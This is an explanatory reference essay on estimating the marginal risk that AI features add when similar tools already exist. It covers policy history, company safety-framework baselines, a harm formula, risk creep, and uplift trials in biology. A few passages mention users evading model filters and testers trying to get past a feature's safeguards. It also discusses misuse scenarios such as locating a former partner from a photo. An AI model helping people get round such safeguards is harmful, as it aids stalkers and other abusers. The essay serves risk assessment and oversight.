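# Judging the marginal risk of AI product features when similar capabilities already exist elsewhere

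## What marginal risk means

Marginal risk is the risk that a product or feature adds to the risk that would exist without it. The idea matters in AI because much of what AI products do was already possible by other means. A company that ships a risky feature can argue that the feature adds no risk because people could already do the same thing with other tools.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) made the general claim that a model adds minimal net risk if it merely copies capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. They were writing about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. They also warned that small increases in risk can compound from one release to the next. Some of these researchers work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models.

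A version of the claim is now law in California, in SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most capable AI models. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes information a model gives if the public can already get it elsewhere in substantially similar form, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The exemption is narrower than the general claim because it covers only information, and the other source cannot be a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots). A company therefore cannot qualify by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information.

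The claim requires more than the existence of another tool. Everyone who uses the feature to do harm must have been able and willing to do the same harm by other means, and those means must work at least as well and do at least as much damage when they work. The feature must also give no extra help to someone who combines it with the older tools. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) checked similar conditions for the case where a rival's riskier model is already out. They questioned whether people intent on misuse would know about the riskier model and whether they could always switch to it easily. They also thought it unlikely that these people would gain nothing from using both models together. Accidents are a separate problem for the claim, because the harm from a chatbot that gives bad health advice probably grows with the number of people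 who use it, whatever else is on the market.

### The terms

Suppose a messaging app adds a button that copies a person's voice from a short recording, and some users copy strangers' voices, call those strangers' parents and ask for money. The button is a *feature*, meaning something a product lets its users do, which is different from what the underlying model could do. The same model may have been in the app for a year, already able to copy voices, before anyone added the button.

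*Absolute risk* is the total risk of voice-cloning fraud from all sources. *Marginal risk* is the part the button adds compared with a stated *baseline*, the state of the world the assessor compares the feature with. Here the baseline might be today's world without the button. An *existing route* is a way to cause the same harm without the feature, such as downloading an open-weight voice model and running it on a laptop.

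*Uplift* is how much better someone does at a task with the feature than with the baseline tools. *Diversion share* (d) is the share of harmful uses of the feature that would otherwise have happened by an existing route. If 1,000 people use the button for fraud, and 200 of them would otherwise have used the downloaded model, d is 0.2.

Uplift and diversion share are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is little help in estimating the other. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison of how people perform a given task with an AI model and with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. Because the researchers assign the task, the study can show that a fraudster would succeed more often with the button, but not how many people would have attempted fraud if the button had never appeared.

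Marginal risk is the part of absolute risk that a decision about the feature can change. It is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk, because the absolute probability of a rare catastrophe is so uncertain. It still has to be expressed as an amount of harm rather than only as a percentage increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The estimate also depends on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that developers choose different baselines, and that a baseline which moves with each release can hide a rise in absolute risk.

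### How the idea entered AI policy

Williams and colleagues note that engineers in nuclear energy and transport compared risks with a baseline before AI companies did. The term "marginal risk" entered AI policy through a debate over open-weight models. Developers who publish a model's weights cannot recall them or monitor how people use them.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) traces the dispute back to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages between February and November because it feared mass disinformation. The company found no evidence of misuse during that period. In August 2022 Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion. Users easily got around its filters, and pornography made with models derived from it spread online, including images resembling real people who had not consented. In March 2023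 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked soon after the company had offered them to researchers, and two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain.

In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) called marginal risk "the critical question" for anyone who wanted to restrict such models. They meant the risk relative to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, or to older technology such as search engines. They found the evidence of marginal risk "quite limited". For example, studies that warned of language models giving out dangerous biological information had not acknowledged that Wikipedia carried the same information. They also argued that the hard part of disinformation is spreading it, which a text generator does not do.

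The US government quickly took up the idea. A presidential order of October 2023 had told the Commerce Department to report on open-weight models, and the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, handled the report. Many commenters supported an analysis of marginal risk, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Some of them had a commercial interest in open release, though that is less likely to explain the Johns Hopkins center's support.

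NTIA set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from search engines, other non-AI technology and smaller AI models. And it had to come from future releases, beyond the risk from models that people could already download. In its *FACT SHEET* (30 July 2024), NTIA called for monitoring open models but not for mandatory restrictions on them.

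NTIA wrote that its marginal-risk approach did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems were already available. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so they may find proof that a release was dangerous only when nobody can undo it. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed the size of the added risk as an open uncertainty.

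### Six steps for judging marginal risk

The most influential method from this debate is the one Kapoor and colleagues published in February 2024. They adapted it from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of writing down who might attack a system and how. An assessor takes six steps:

1. Name the threat: the kind of misuse, the way someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. A lone hacker and a state have very different resources.
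2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as laws against distributing child abuse material.
4. Give the evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. A model that lets people do something new, or in such volume that the police cannot keep up, adds to it.
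5. Work out how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An assessor can apply the same steps to a product feature with hardly any change, by replacing "open-weight models" with the feature. A company that says "people can already do this" has begun the second step but usually hasn't addressed the fourth.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. The first was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software, and they judged its marginal risk low. Attackers had already been finding flaws this way for years, with free tools such as Metasploit and with fuzzers, programs that feed another program strange inputs until it breaks. Defenders used the same tools to find and patch flaws first. The researchers knew of no evidence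 that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open-weight models. It was also unclear that keeping a model closed would help much, because a request to find a flaw in code is often legitimate. When the researchers gave the same faulty code to ChatGPT, a closed product, and to the open-weight Llama 2, both found the problem.

The second was the digital alteration of photographs to make sexual images of people who have not consented. People had already used Photoshop for this for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images with cruder techniques. Yet the authors judged the marginal risk of open-weight models considerable. Users could train a model further to depict one person, and once somebody had shared the result, people with no skill could use it. Many of the models ran on a phone or a laptop, and users could remove the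 developer's safeguards. There were already victims. The authors thought it was too late to stop the models from spreading, though platforms could still act against the images and against versions of the models built to make them.

This second case is a problem for the "already available" defence. The capability had been available for decades, but it came to require less skill and effort, so more people could use it, and more often.

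Both verdicts date from early 2024. The low one rested on stated assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. By February 2026, AI systems could find software flaws that criminals can exploit, and underground markets were selling ready-made AI attack tools, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). These findings concern AI systems in general and don't isolate what open weights add, but they are reason enough to redo the assessment before quoting the old result.

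The paper also applies its six steps to seven earlier studies, one for each common kind of misuse, and finds six of them incomplete. A study of personalised scam emails identified the threat clearly but barely examined how well existing email filters would catch the messages. A study of biological weapons did not compare the information AI provided with what anyone could find on the internet. A study of disinformation showed that AI made the text cheaper to write but did not establish whether the text would persuade anybody.

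Seven studies is a small sample, and the checklist did not exist when the researchers did them. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study may still be sound. On its own, though, it shows neither that open-weight models increase risk nor that they are harmless, so a company gains little by citing the gaps in its critics' evidence.

The method has three limits that its authors acknowledge. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, or to count what society loses if a developer holds a model back. It covers only known risks. It can show that developers and social media platforms need to act together, but it can't make them do so. Their definition also covers only intentional misuse, which is a serious omission for a feature with millions of ordinary users, because much of the harm may be accidental. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk more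 broadly, as any increase in risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose.

### A formula for added harm

The six steps organise an argument without producing a number. The formula used throughout this reference is its own simplification, meant to show which facts the answer depends on:

added harm = U × (p1·h1 − d·p0·h0)

U is the number of harmful uses of the feature, including accidental ones. p1 is the chance that such a use succeeds, which for an accident means only that the harm happens, and h1 is the harm from each success. p0 and h0 are the same quantities for the existing route, and d is the diversion share. The first product in the bracket is the harm per use with the feature, and the second is the harm per use that would have happened anyway.

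*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert review. The marginal risk is whatever language models add to that estimate.

As an invented example, suppose fraudsters use the voice-copying button 10,000 times. The button works nine times in ten (p1 = 0.9), the downloaded model works half the time (p0 = 0.5), and each success does one unit of harm with either tool. If the fraudsters would otherwise have used the downloaded model in a fifth of these cases (d = 0.2), the added harm is 10,000 × (0.9 − 0.2 × 0.5), or 8,000 units. If they would have used it in every case (d = 1), the added harm is 10,000 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 4,000 units.

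Marginal risk has two parts. The first is harm from uses that would never have happened without the feature. The second is the change in harm from people who would have tried anyway and now succeed more or less often.

| d | p1 | p0 | From uses that are new | From diverted uses | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
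| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7,200 | 0 | 7,200 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 400 | −2,400 | −2,000 |

The third row is relevant when a company says the capability already exists. The existing route is exactly as effective as the feature, but the feature still adds 7,200 units of harm because most of the people who misuse it would not have bothered with the other route. Added harm falls to zero only in the fourth row, where the routes are equally effective and the diversion share, d, is 1. If the feature does more harm per attempt than the existing route, it adds harm whatever the diversion share, since d cannot go above 1.

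In the formula, p0 is the success rate of the people who would actually have taken the existing route, and they are probably more skilled than the feature's average user. U and d can differ greatly between groups such as professional criminals and bored teenagers, so it is often better to apply the formula to each group separately and add the results. The formula leaves out benefits, defenders' responses, and the extra harm someone might do by using the feature and the older tools together.

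The last row of the table shows that a feature can reduce harm. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot whether they can take two medicines together, and the combination is dangerous. The chatbot usually warns them against it, but one case in five ends in harm, so 2,000 people are harmed. Without the chatbot, 8,000 of them would have asked on a web forum, where the advice is worse and half the cases end in harm, so 4,000 would have been harmed. The other 2,000 would never have considered the combination. The added harm is therefore 2,000 − 4,000 = −2,000.

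That result depends on people accepting the chatbot's answer. If the users were determined fraudsters instead of patients, with the same numbers, those who fail with the safer feature may go back to the existing route. Of the 8,000 who would have used that route anyway, 6,400 would fail with the feature, and half of those would then succeed by the existing route. That adds 3,200 harms, so the feature would increase harms by 1,200 instead of reducing them by 2,000.

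## Naming the harm and choosing the comparison

An assessor of marginal risk begins by stating in one sentence who suffers the harm, who causes it, through which action and in what setting. The assessor then chooses the baseline. A poor choice at either step can decide the result before any testing starts.

### Stating the harm

Suppose a company adds a chatbot feature that works out where someone took a photo. If the assessor describes the harm as "loss of privacy", almost any existing tool looks equivalent. Phone books list addresses, search engines turn up old posts, and social networks show who knows whom. These all reduce somebody's privacy, so the company can say its feature adds nothing new.

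A better statement would be: "A violent man finds the new home of the woman who left him by working out where she took a photo that she posted online." The phone book is no substitute here, because the woman has only just moved and isn't in it. An image search might find only other copies of her photo. A skilled hobbyist might recognise the street from a church tower and a bus stop, but the man would have to find the hobbyist and explain what he wanted. An assessor can check each of these points, but couldn't check whether a phone book is as bad for "privacy" as a chatbot.

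The sentence leaves out the chatbot because adding "by using the chatbot" would exclude every other tool by definition and make the assessment unfair to the company.

It often helps to include how many people could do the harm and how much it would cost them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities, counts a risk as "net new" if existing tools could not produce the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". In 2021, a skilled person could already identify a street from a photo. If the feature lets thousands of unskilled people do it in a minute for free, the outcome is new under this wording, even though the basic capability is not. OpenAI applies the test only to disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it would not cover the photo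 feature, but an assessor can borrow the wording.

The statement of harm is a short version of what risk analysts call a risk model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a causal path from hazard to harm, with an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), AI companies do something similar for catastrophic misuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Analysts start with a broad disaster, such as a biological attack, and narrow it to a specific kind of attacker and weapon. They then list the tasks involved, the model capabilities that would help and the other tools the attacker would need.

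One feature usually needs several statements of harm, because the added risk can depend on who is doing the harm. A government that wants to find a dissident from a photo can already pay trained analysts to do it, so the feature may add little to what it can do. A violent man trying to find someone from a photo has no analysts, so the feature may add more to what he can do. An assessment that groups both as "malicious users" will probably misjudge the added risk for at least one of them.

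### Misuse, accidents and effects on society

The existence of other tools matters most for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a harmful result may look for another way to get it. In an accident, nobody is trying to cause the harm. For example, a rescue team might ask the chatbot where a lost hiker took her last photo, and the chatbot might name the wrong valley. Another chatbot that makes the same mistake is relevant only if the team would have asked it instead. If they would otherwise have phoned a local guide, the chatbot should be compared with the guide.

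Accidents from different sources also add up. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* calls marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous AI, and compares AI developers to a biology lab with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If nine other labs are just as careless, the chance that at least one of them starts a pandemic in a given month is about 8.6%. The tenth lab raises the chance to about 9.6%, so its marginal risk is almost a full percentage point. The post is right that other people's recklessness is no excuse here, but a correct calculation of marginal risk leads to the same conclusion.

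Some harms have no single victim or culprit. If people come to believe that any stranger can find their home from a photo, they may stop posting pictures of their children or their gardens. Whether they stop depends on what they believe about all such tools together. If older tools have already changed their behaviour, the feature adds little harm. But if only specialists used the older tools and most people felt safe, a feature in a popular chatbot could change their minds.

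To settle this, the assessor needs to compare how people behave before and after release, for example by tracking how many post photos of their homes. Testing what one user can do with one tool isn't enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly treats many risks of harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, as better suited to monitoring after release than to testing a model beforehand.

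### Five possible baselines

Suppose testers ask 100 untrained people to identify the street shown in a photo within ten minutes, and 60 succeed with the new feature. The table gives invented results for five baselines, each used to answer a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Successes with the baseline | Added by the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | How much does AI as a whole help with this harm? | 2 | 58 |
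| Tools of 2021 | How much more can people do than they could in 2021? | 5 | 55 |
| The company's previous version | What did this update change? | 40 | 20 |
| The best tool now available | What would someone gain by switching to this feature? | 55 | 5 |
| The same feature, but it refuses photos of homes | What could this safeguard prevent? | 10 | 50 |

The feature is the same in every row, yet the company and a critic can both be truthful when the company reports that it adds 5 successes per 100 people and the critic replies that it adds 58. These are only success rates, and the amount of harm also depends on the number of misuses and the diversion share.

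The last row is often closest to the real decision, because a company can usually change a feature instead of releasing it as is or cancelling it. But the safeguard prevents 50 successes only if the people it stops give up. If they all moved to the best rival tool, at least 55 of the 100 would still succeed, so the safeguard would prevent at most 5.

The company's previous version is a natural baseline for engineers, who want to know whether an update made things worse. It is a weak baseline for anybody else, because if the old version was already dangerous, a small difference from it doesn't show that the new one is safe.

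"The best tool now available" is also ambiguous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that developers haven't settled whether the baseline should include a company's own AI systems or only those of its competitors. If a company's own systems count, it can release a risky tool in spring and cite that tool in autumn as proof that the capability already exists. The law sometimes limits this choice, as California's SB 53 does by excluding other foundation models from the baseline.

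When an AI system takes over a job that people already do, those people are the baseline. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers an organisation that has two people score every application and wants to replace one of them with a language model. It proposes comparing the new pairing of person and model with the original pair of reviewers, because nobody can say which past scores were correct. It adds that organisations tend to accept an existing process because it hasn't failed badly or because they have nothing better. Few have measured its risk, so a model that does as well as the old process may still be unsafe.

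### What the companies compare with

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed the safety policies of major AI developers and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. They call a baseline "pre-AI" if it excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, and "post-AI" if it includes the most dangerous models that people can already use.

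OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a pre-AI baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers' abilities with what they could do in 2024. For hacking, OpenAI asks whether a model removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, without naming a year.

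The 2021 comparison is still in use. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework has three tiers for biological and chemical risk, and the middle one repeats the 2021 wording. The baseline for the lowest tier is public information and search engines, with no year given. In practice, this differs from the 2021 baseline because search engines now offer answers written by AI.

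Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or reached the most serious thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, still applied the existing framework to the hacking abilities of a model called Astra.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July refers to 2023 for one threshold, on novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Those models were already capable chatbots, whereas ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so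 a new model would appear to add less risk against Anthropic's baseline than against OpenAI's 2021 baseline. Alaga and Chen's "pre-AI" group would cover both.

Anthropic's threshold for weapons that already exist depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and it doesn't specify a baseline year. The threshold for automated AI research is based on how the pace of progress compares with the pace expected without significant help from AI. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described a fixed 2023 baseline for Anthropic's initial risk assessments in general, so that year may now matter less.

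Meta has changed its test more than the others. In its 2025 framework, Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. It looked for outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, including other companies' leading models. A model would not meet that test if even one rival model had the same ability.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a replacement on 8 April, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Under the new framework, Meta judges whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. A model can contribute substantially to an attack even if a rival model would have served just as well, so the rival's existence no longer decides the question. Meta also picks a "reference class" of comparable models, both its own and other companies', and says it will publish their test results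 alongside those of the new model. This would give outsiders some of the information they need to make the comparison themselves.

As of June 2025, Microsoft and Amazon both compared their models with the tools available at the time, and Microsoft explicitly included open-weight models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind has since gone further by allowing comparisons with competitors to justify a release.

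### How small increases add up

A baseline of currently available tools moves every time someone releases a better tool. Alaga and Chen warn that each new model can then look safe by itself while the total risk from AI becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

The arithmetic is the same as for compound interest. Suppose the risk starts at 100 units, each release raises it 5% above the previous release's level, and each safety report uses the previous release as its baseline.

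| Release | Increase in the safety report | Units added by this release | Total risk | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0 | 105.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 6.1 | 127.6 | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 7.8 | 162.9 | 63% |
| 15 | 5% | 9.9 | 207.9 | 108% |

After ten releases that each raise the risk by 5%, the risk is 63% above where it started (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though every report correctly gave the increase as 5%. Each 5% is also a larger amount of risk than the last, so the tenth release adds over 50% more risk than the first did.

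If a company's rule were that no release may add more than 10% to the risk, all fifteen releases would pass. A rule that total risk must stay below 150 units would stop the ninth. The total would grow in the same way if five companies took turns releasing models and each compared its model with the best one available, yet no company would report an increase above 5%.

Real increases won't be this regular, and some releases may lower the risk. If each release added 5% of the original level instead of the latest one, the total increase after ten releases would be 50%. In practice, the growth may be harder to see than in the table, because most estimates of catastrophic AI risk are in words rather than numbers. A reader can tell very little about the total increase from ten reports of "no significant increase".

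One careless company can also raise the baseline a lot with a single release. If its tool raises the total from 100 to 140, everyone who compares with the best available tool now starts from 140. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this problem too.

### The case for moving the baseline

A fixed baseline avoids all this, but it can require safeguards that no longer prevent any harm. Suppose someone publishes a free tool that finds streets from photos as well as the chatbot, with 60 successes in 100, and everyone who would misuse the chatbot knows about the tool and is willing to use it. Compared with the tools of 2021, the chatbot still adds 55 successes, so a rule tied to 2021 would still make the company block photos of homes. The violent man would find the address with the free tool, and someone trying to identify the house in an old family photo would have lost a useful feature.

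The 2021 comparison measures how much the world has changed since 2021, and the company can't undo most of that change by altering one feature. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. It also argues that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while its rivals use weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to keep to one without industry-wide standards. Those last two arguments may be right, but the Forum's members have an obvious interest in them.

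The example depends on a diversion share of 1. If half of the would-be abusers would not bother with the free tool, the safeguard prevents half of the harm it targets.

Even when everyone would switch to another tool, a moving baseline can hide shared responsibility. Suppose two companies offer equally good photo features and no other tool comes close. Each can correctly report a marginal risk of zero, because if it withdrew its feature, people would use the other one. Yet the two features together account for the entire rise since 2021, and if both companies added the safeguard, most of the harm would stop.

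### Reporting both figures

A company can avoid part of each problem by publishing two comparisons, one with a fixed year and one with the best tool now available. For the photo feature in the first table, the report would list 55 added successes per 100 people compared with 2021 and 5 compared with today's best tool. Readers worried about risk creep can follow the fixed-year figure from one release to the next, while those worried about pointless safeguards can check the comparison with today's best tool. Chen and colleagues also recommend reporting the difference from each of the assessor's declared baselines.

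Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to say when that risk is significant even if its own share is small compared with other developers'. If AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its judgement, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive. Anthropic itself judges whether these requirements apply, which weakens them somewhat.

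These two figures alone don't settle the decision. When the increase since 2021 is large but the increase over today's best tool is small, the harm may be serious but impossible for any one company to prevent. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest because it requires several companies to act together, or a government to step in.

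The fixed comparison also gets harder to make each year. Nobody can now give test subjects the search engines of 2021, so assessors have to rely on old results or ask people not to use newer tools. It is still worth choosing and recording both baselines before testing begins, because a company that waits for the results can pick whichever row of the table suits it.

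## Testing whether existing tools can really do the same

A company that says "people can already do this" implies that the success rate with the feature (p1) is about equal to the success rate by an existing route (p0). The most direct way to check is to run an uplift study.

### How an uplift study works

Suppose the company behind the photo feature says that a free tool already finds streets just as well. A researcher could test this claim by randomly assigning several hundred people to two groups. The control group gets the existing tools, and the feature group gets those tools plus the feature. Without random assignment, the most motivated and skilled people might choose the feature, and their success would make it look better than it is.

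The participants should resemble the people who would do the harm. If the concern is a violent man with no training who is looking for his former partner, the researcher should recruit ordinary adults. Professional investigators might succeed with either set of tools, so a study of them could miss how much the feature helps untrained people. Researchers can't recruit real stalkers, and volunteers will rarely try as hard, though a cash bonus for each address they find helps a little.

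The researcher has to give the control group the free tool and show them where to find it. If the group has only a search engine, the study measures what AI adds to ordinary searching, which doesn't test the company's claim. If participants have to find the tool themselves, p0 will also reflect how many never discovered it, which the estimate of the diversion share should account for instead. The feature group should have the free tool too, because a real user would have both and might do better by checking one against the other.

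The task should come as close to the whole harm as ethics allow. Volunteers who have recently moved could supply photos taken near their new homes, and participants would try to find the addresses. A test that asked only for the city would be easier to run, but knowing the city isn't enough for the man to find her home.

The time limit alone can decide the result. If a task takes one minute with the feature and an hour with the free tool, people using the feature will do far better in a ten-minute test, but both groups may do equally well if they have a weekend. The researcher should allow about as much time as a determined offender would spend, and record when each person succeeds as well as whether they do.

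Before the study begins, the researcher writes down what counts as success, for example naming the correct building within two guesses. Whoever marks the answers should not know which group they came from. People who give up count as failures, because a tool that makes people give up is less useful to an offender.

The researcher also has to decide whether to leave the feature's safeguards on. Testing with them off shows how much the feature could help someone who got past them. The formula for added harm uses the success rate with the product as released, so to measure that rate, the researcher leaves the safeguards on and lets participants try to get past them, as an offender would.

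The share of the feature group that succeeds estimates p1, and the share of the control group that succeeds estimates p0. Both estimates apply only to people like the participants, so the study's p0 will be too low if the free tool's real users are more skilled than the participants.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "the same"

Suppose the researcher tests only 80 people, 40 in each group. With the feature, 24 of the 40 find the address (60%), and with the existing tools 20 of the 40 do (50%). The difference is 10 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is approximately:

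(p1 − p0) ± 1.96 × √(p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0)

Here n1 and n0 are the numbers of people in the two groups. The result is 0.10 ± 0.22, a range of −12 to +32 percentage points. Roughly speaking, the data are compatible with any true difference in that range. The range includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, and the company may announce that the study found no significant difference between its feature and the free tool.

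But the range also includes +32, so the study is too small to rule out that the feature helps about a third of its users find an address they would otherwise have missed. A company that wanted a finding of "no significant difference" could get one almost every time by testing eight people.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the company. Before the study, the researcher sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that is small enough to ignore. The tools count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval falls inside the margin. For a harmful task, only the upper end of the interval matters, since nobody will object if the feature turns out to be worse than the free tool at finding victims. (Statisticians commonly use a 90% interval for this test. The 95% interval is slightly stricter.)

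The table shows four invented studies with a margin of 10 points.

| People per group | Success with the feature | Success with existing tools | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 50% | +10 | −12 to +32 | Too uncertain to say |
| 1,000 | 60% | 58% | +2 | −2 to +6 | Equivalent within the margin |
| 2,000 | 60% | 55% | +5 | +2 to +8 | Feature better, but within the margin |
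| 400 | 60% | 40% | +20 | +13 to +27 | Feature better by more than the margin |

The studies with 40 and 1,000 people per group both found no significant difference, but only the larger one supports the company's claim that the feature adds little. The study with 2,000 people per group also supports that claim, even though it found a significant difference.

Choosing the margin means deciding how much extra harm to accept. If 10,000 people misuse the photo feature and all of them would otherwise have used the free tool, a margin of 10 points means accepting that up to 1,000 more victims could be found. Somebody has to set the margin before the results come in, because afterwards the company can pick one just wide enough for the feature to pass.

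Narrower margins require larger samples. If both tools work half the time, the researcher needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the feature is less than 10 percentage points better. A 5-point margin requires about 1,570 per group. Few AI studies with human participants are close to that size, so most are too small to show equivalence even where it exists.

### What the biology trials found

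The best-known uplift studies concern biological weapons. In January 2024, OpenAI published one in which 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

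The research institute RAND published a study in the same month. Small teams planned a biological attack on paper, some using only the internet and some also using a 2023 language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Both studies had samples too small to show that chatbots added nothing to the internet, though people soon cited them as evidence of this. Neither study included laboratory work.

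Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, then ran a trial in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions there between June and August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours before the random assignment, in using a chatbot.

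The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked their access to chatbots and to the AI summaries in search results. The other 77 people had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 became available partway through. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success before the trial began.

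That measure was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

This trial also shows why the margin has to suit the task. An approximate interval for the difference runs from −10 to +7 points, which would pass the 10-point margin from the photo example. But only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, so another 7 points would double the success rate. When successes are rare, it makes more sense to set the margin as a ratio. With a margin of 1.5 times the control group's rate, the trial would have fallen far short of showing equivalence.

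The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Other measures suggest the chatbots helped somewhat. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. On one routine skill, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this model after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it uses far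 more of the data.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Those who had chatbots thought less of them by the end, while those without increasingly believed that a chatbot would have helped. On a task where the models had to analyse genetic sequences, they often gave wrong answers, and a beginner had little chance of noticing the errors.

The trial is of limited use to a company that wants to say "people can already do this", because its control group had no AI at all. It measured what the chatbots of mid-2025 added to the internet. To measure what a new chatbot adds to older ones, a study would give the control group last year's models and the other group this year's. The models in the trial are also well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

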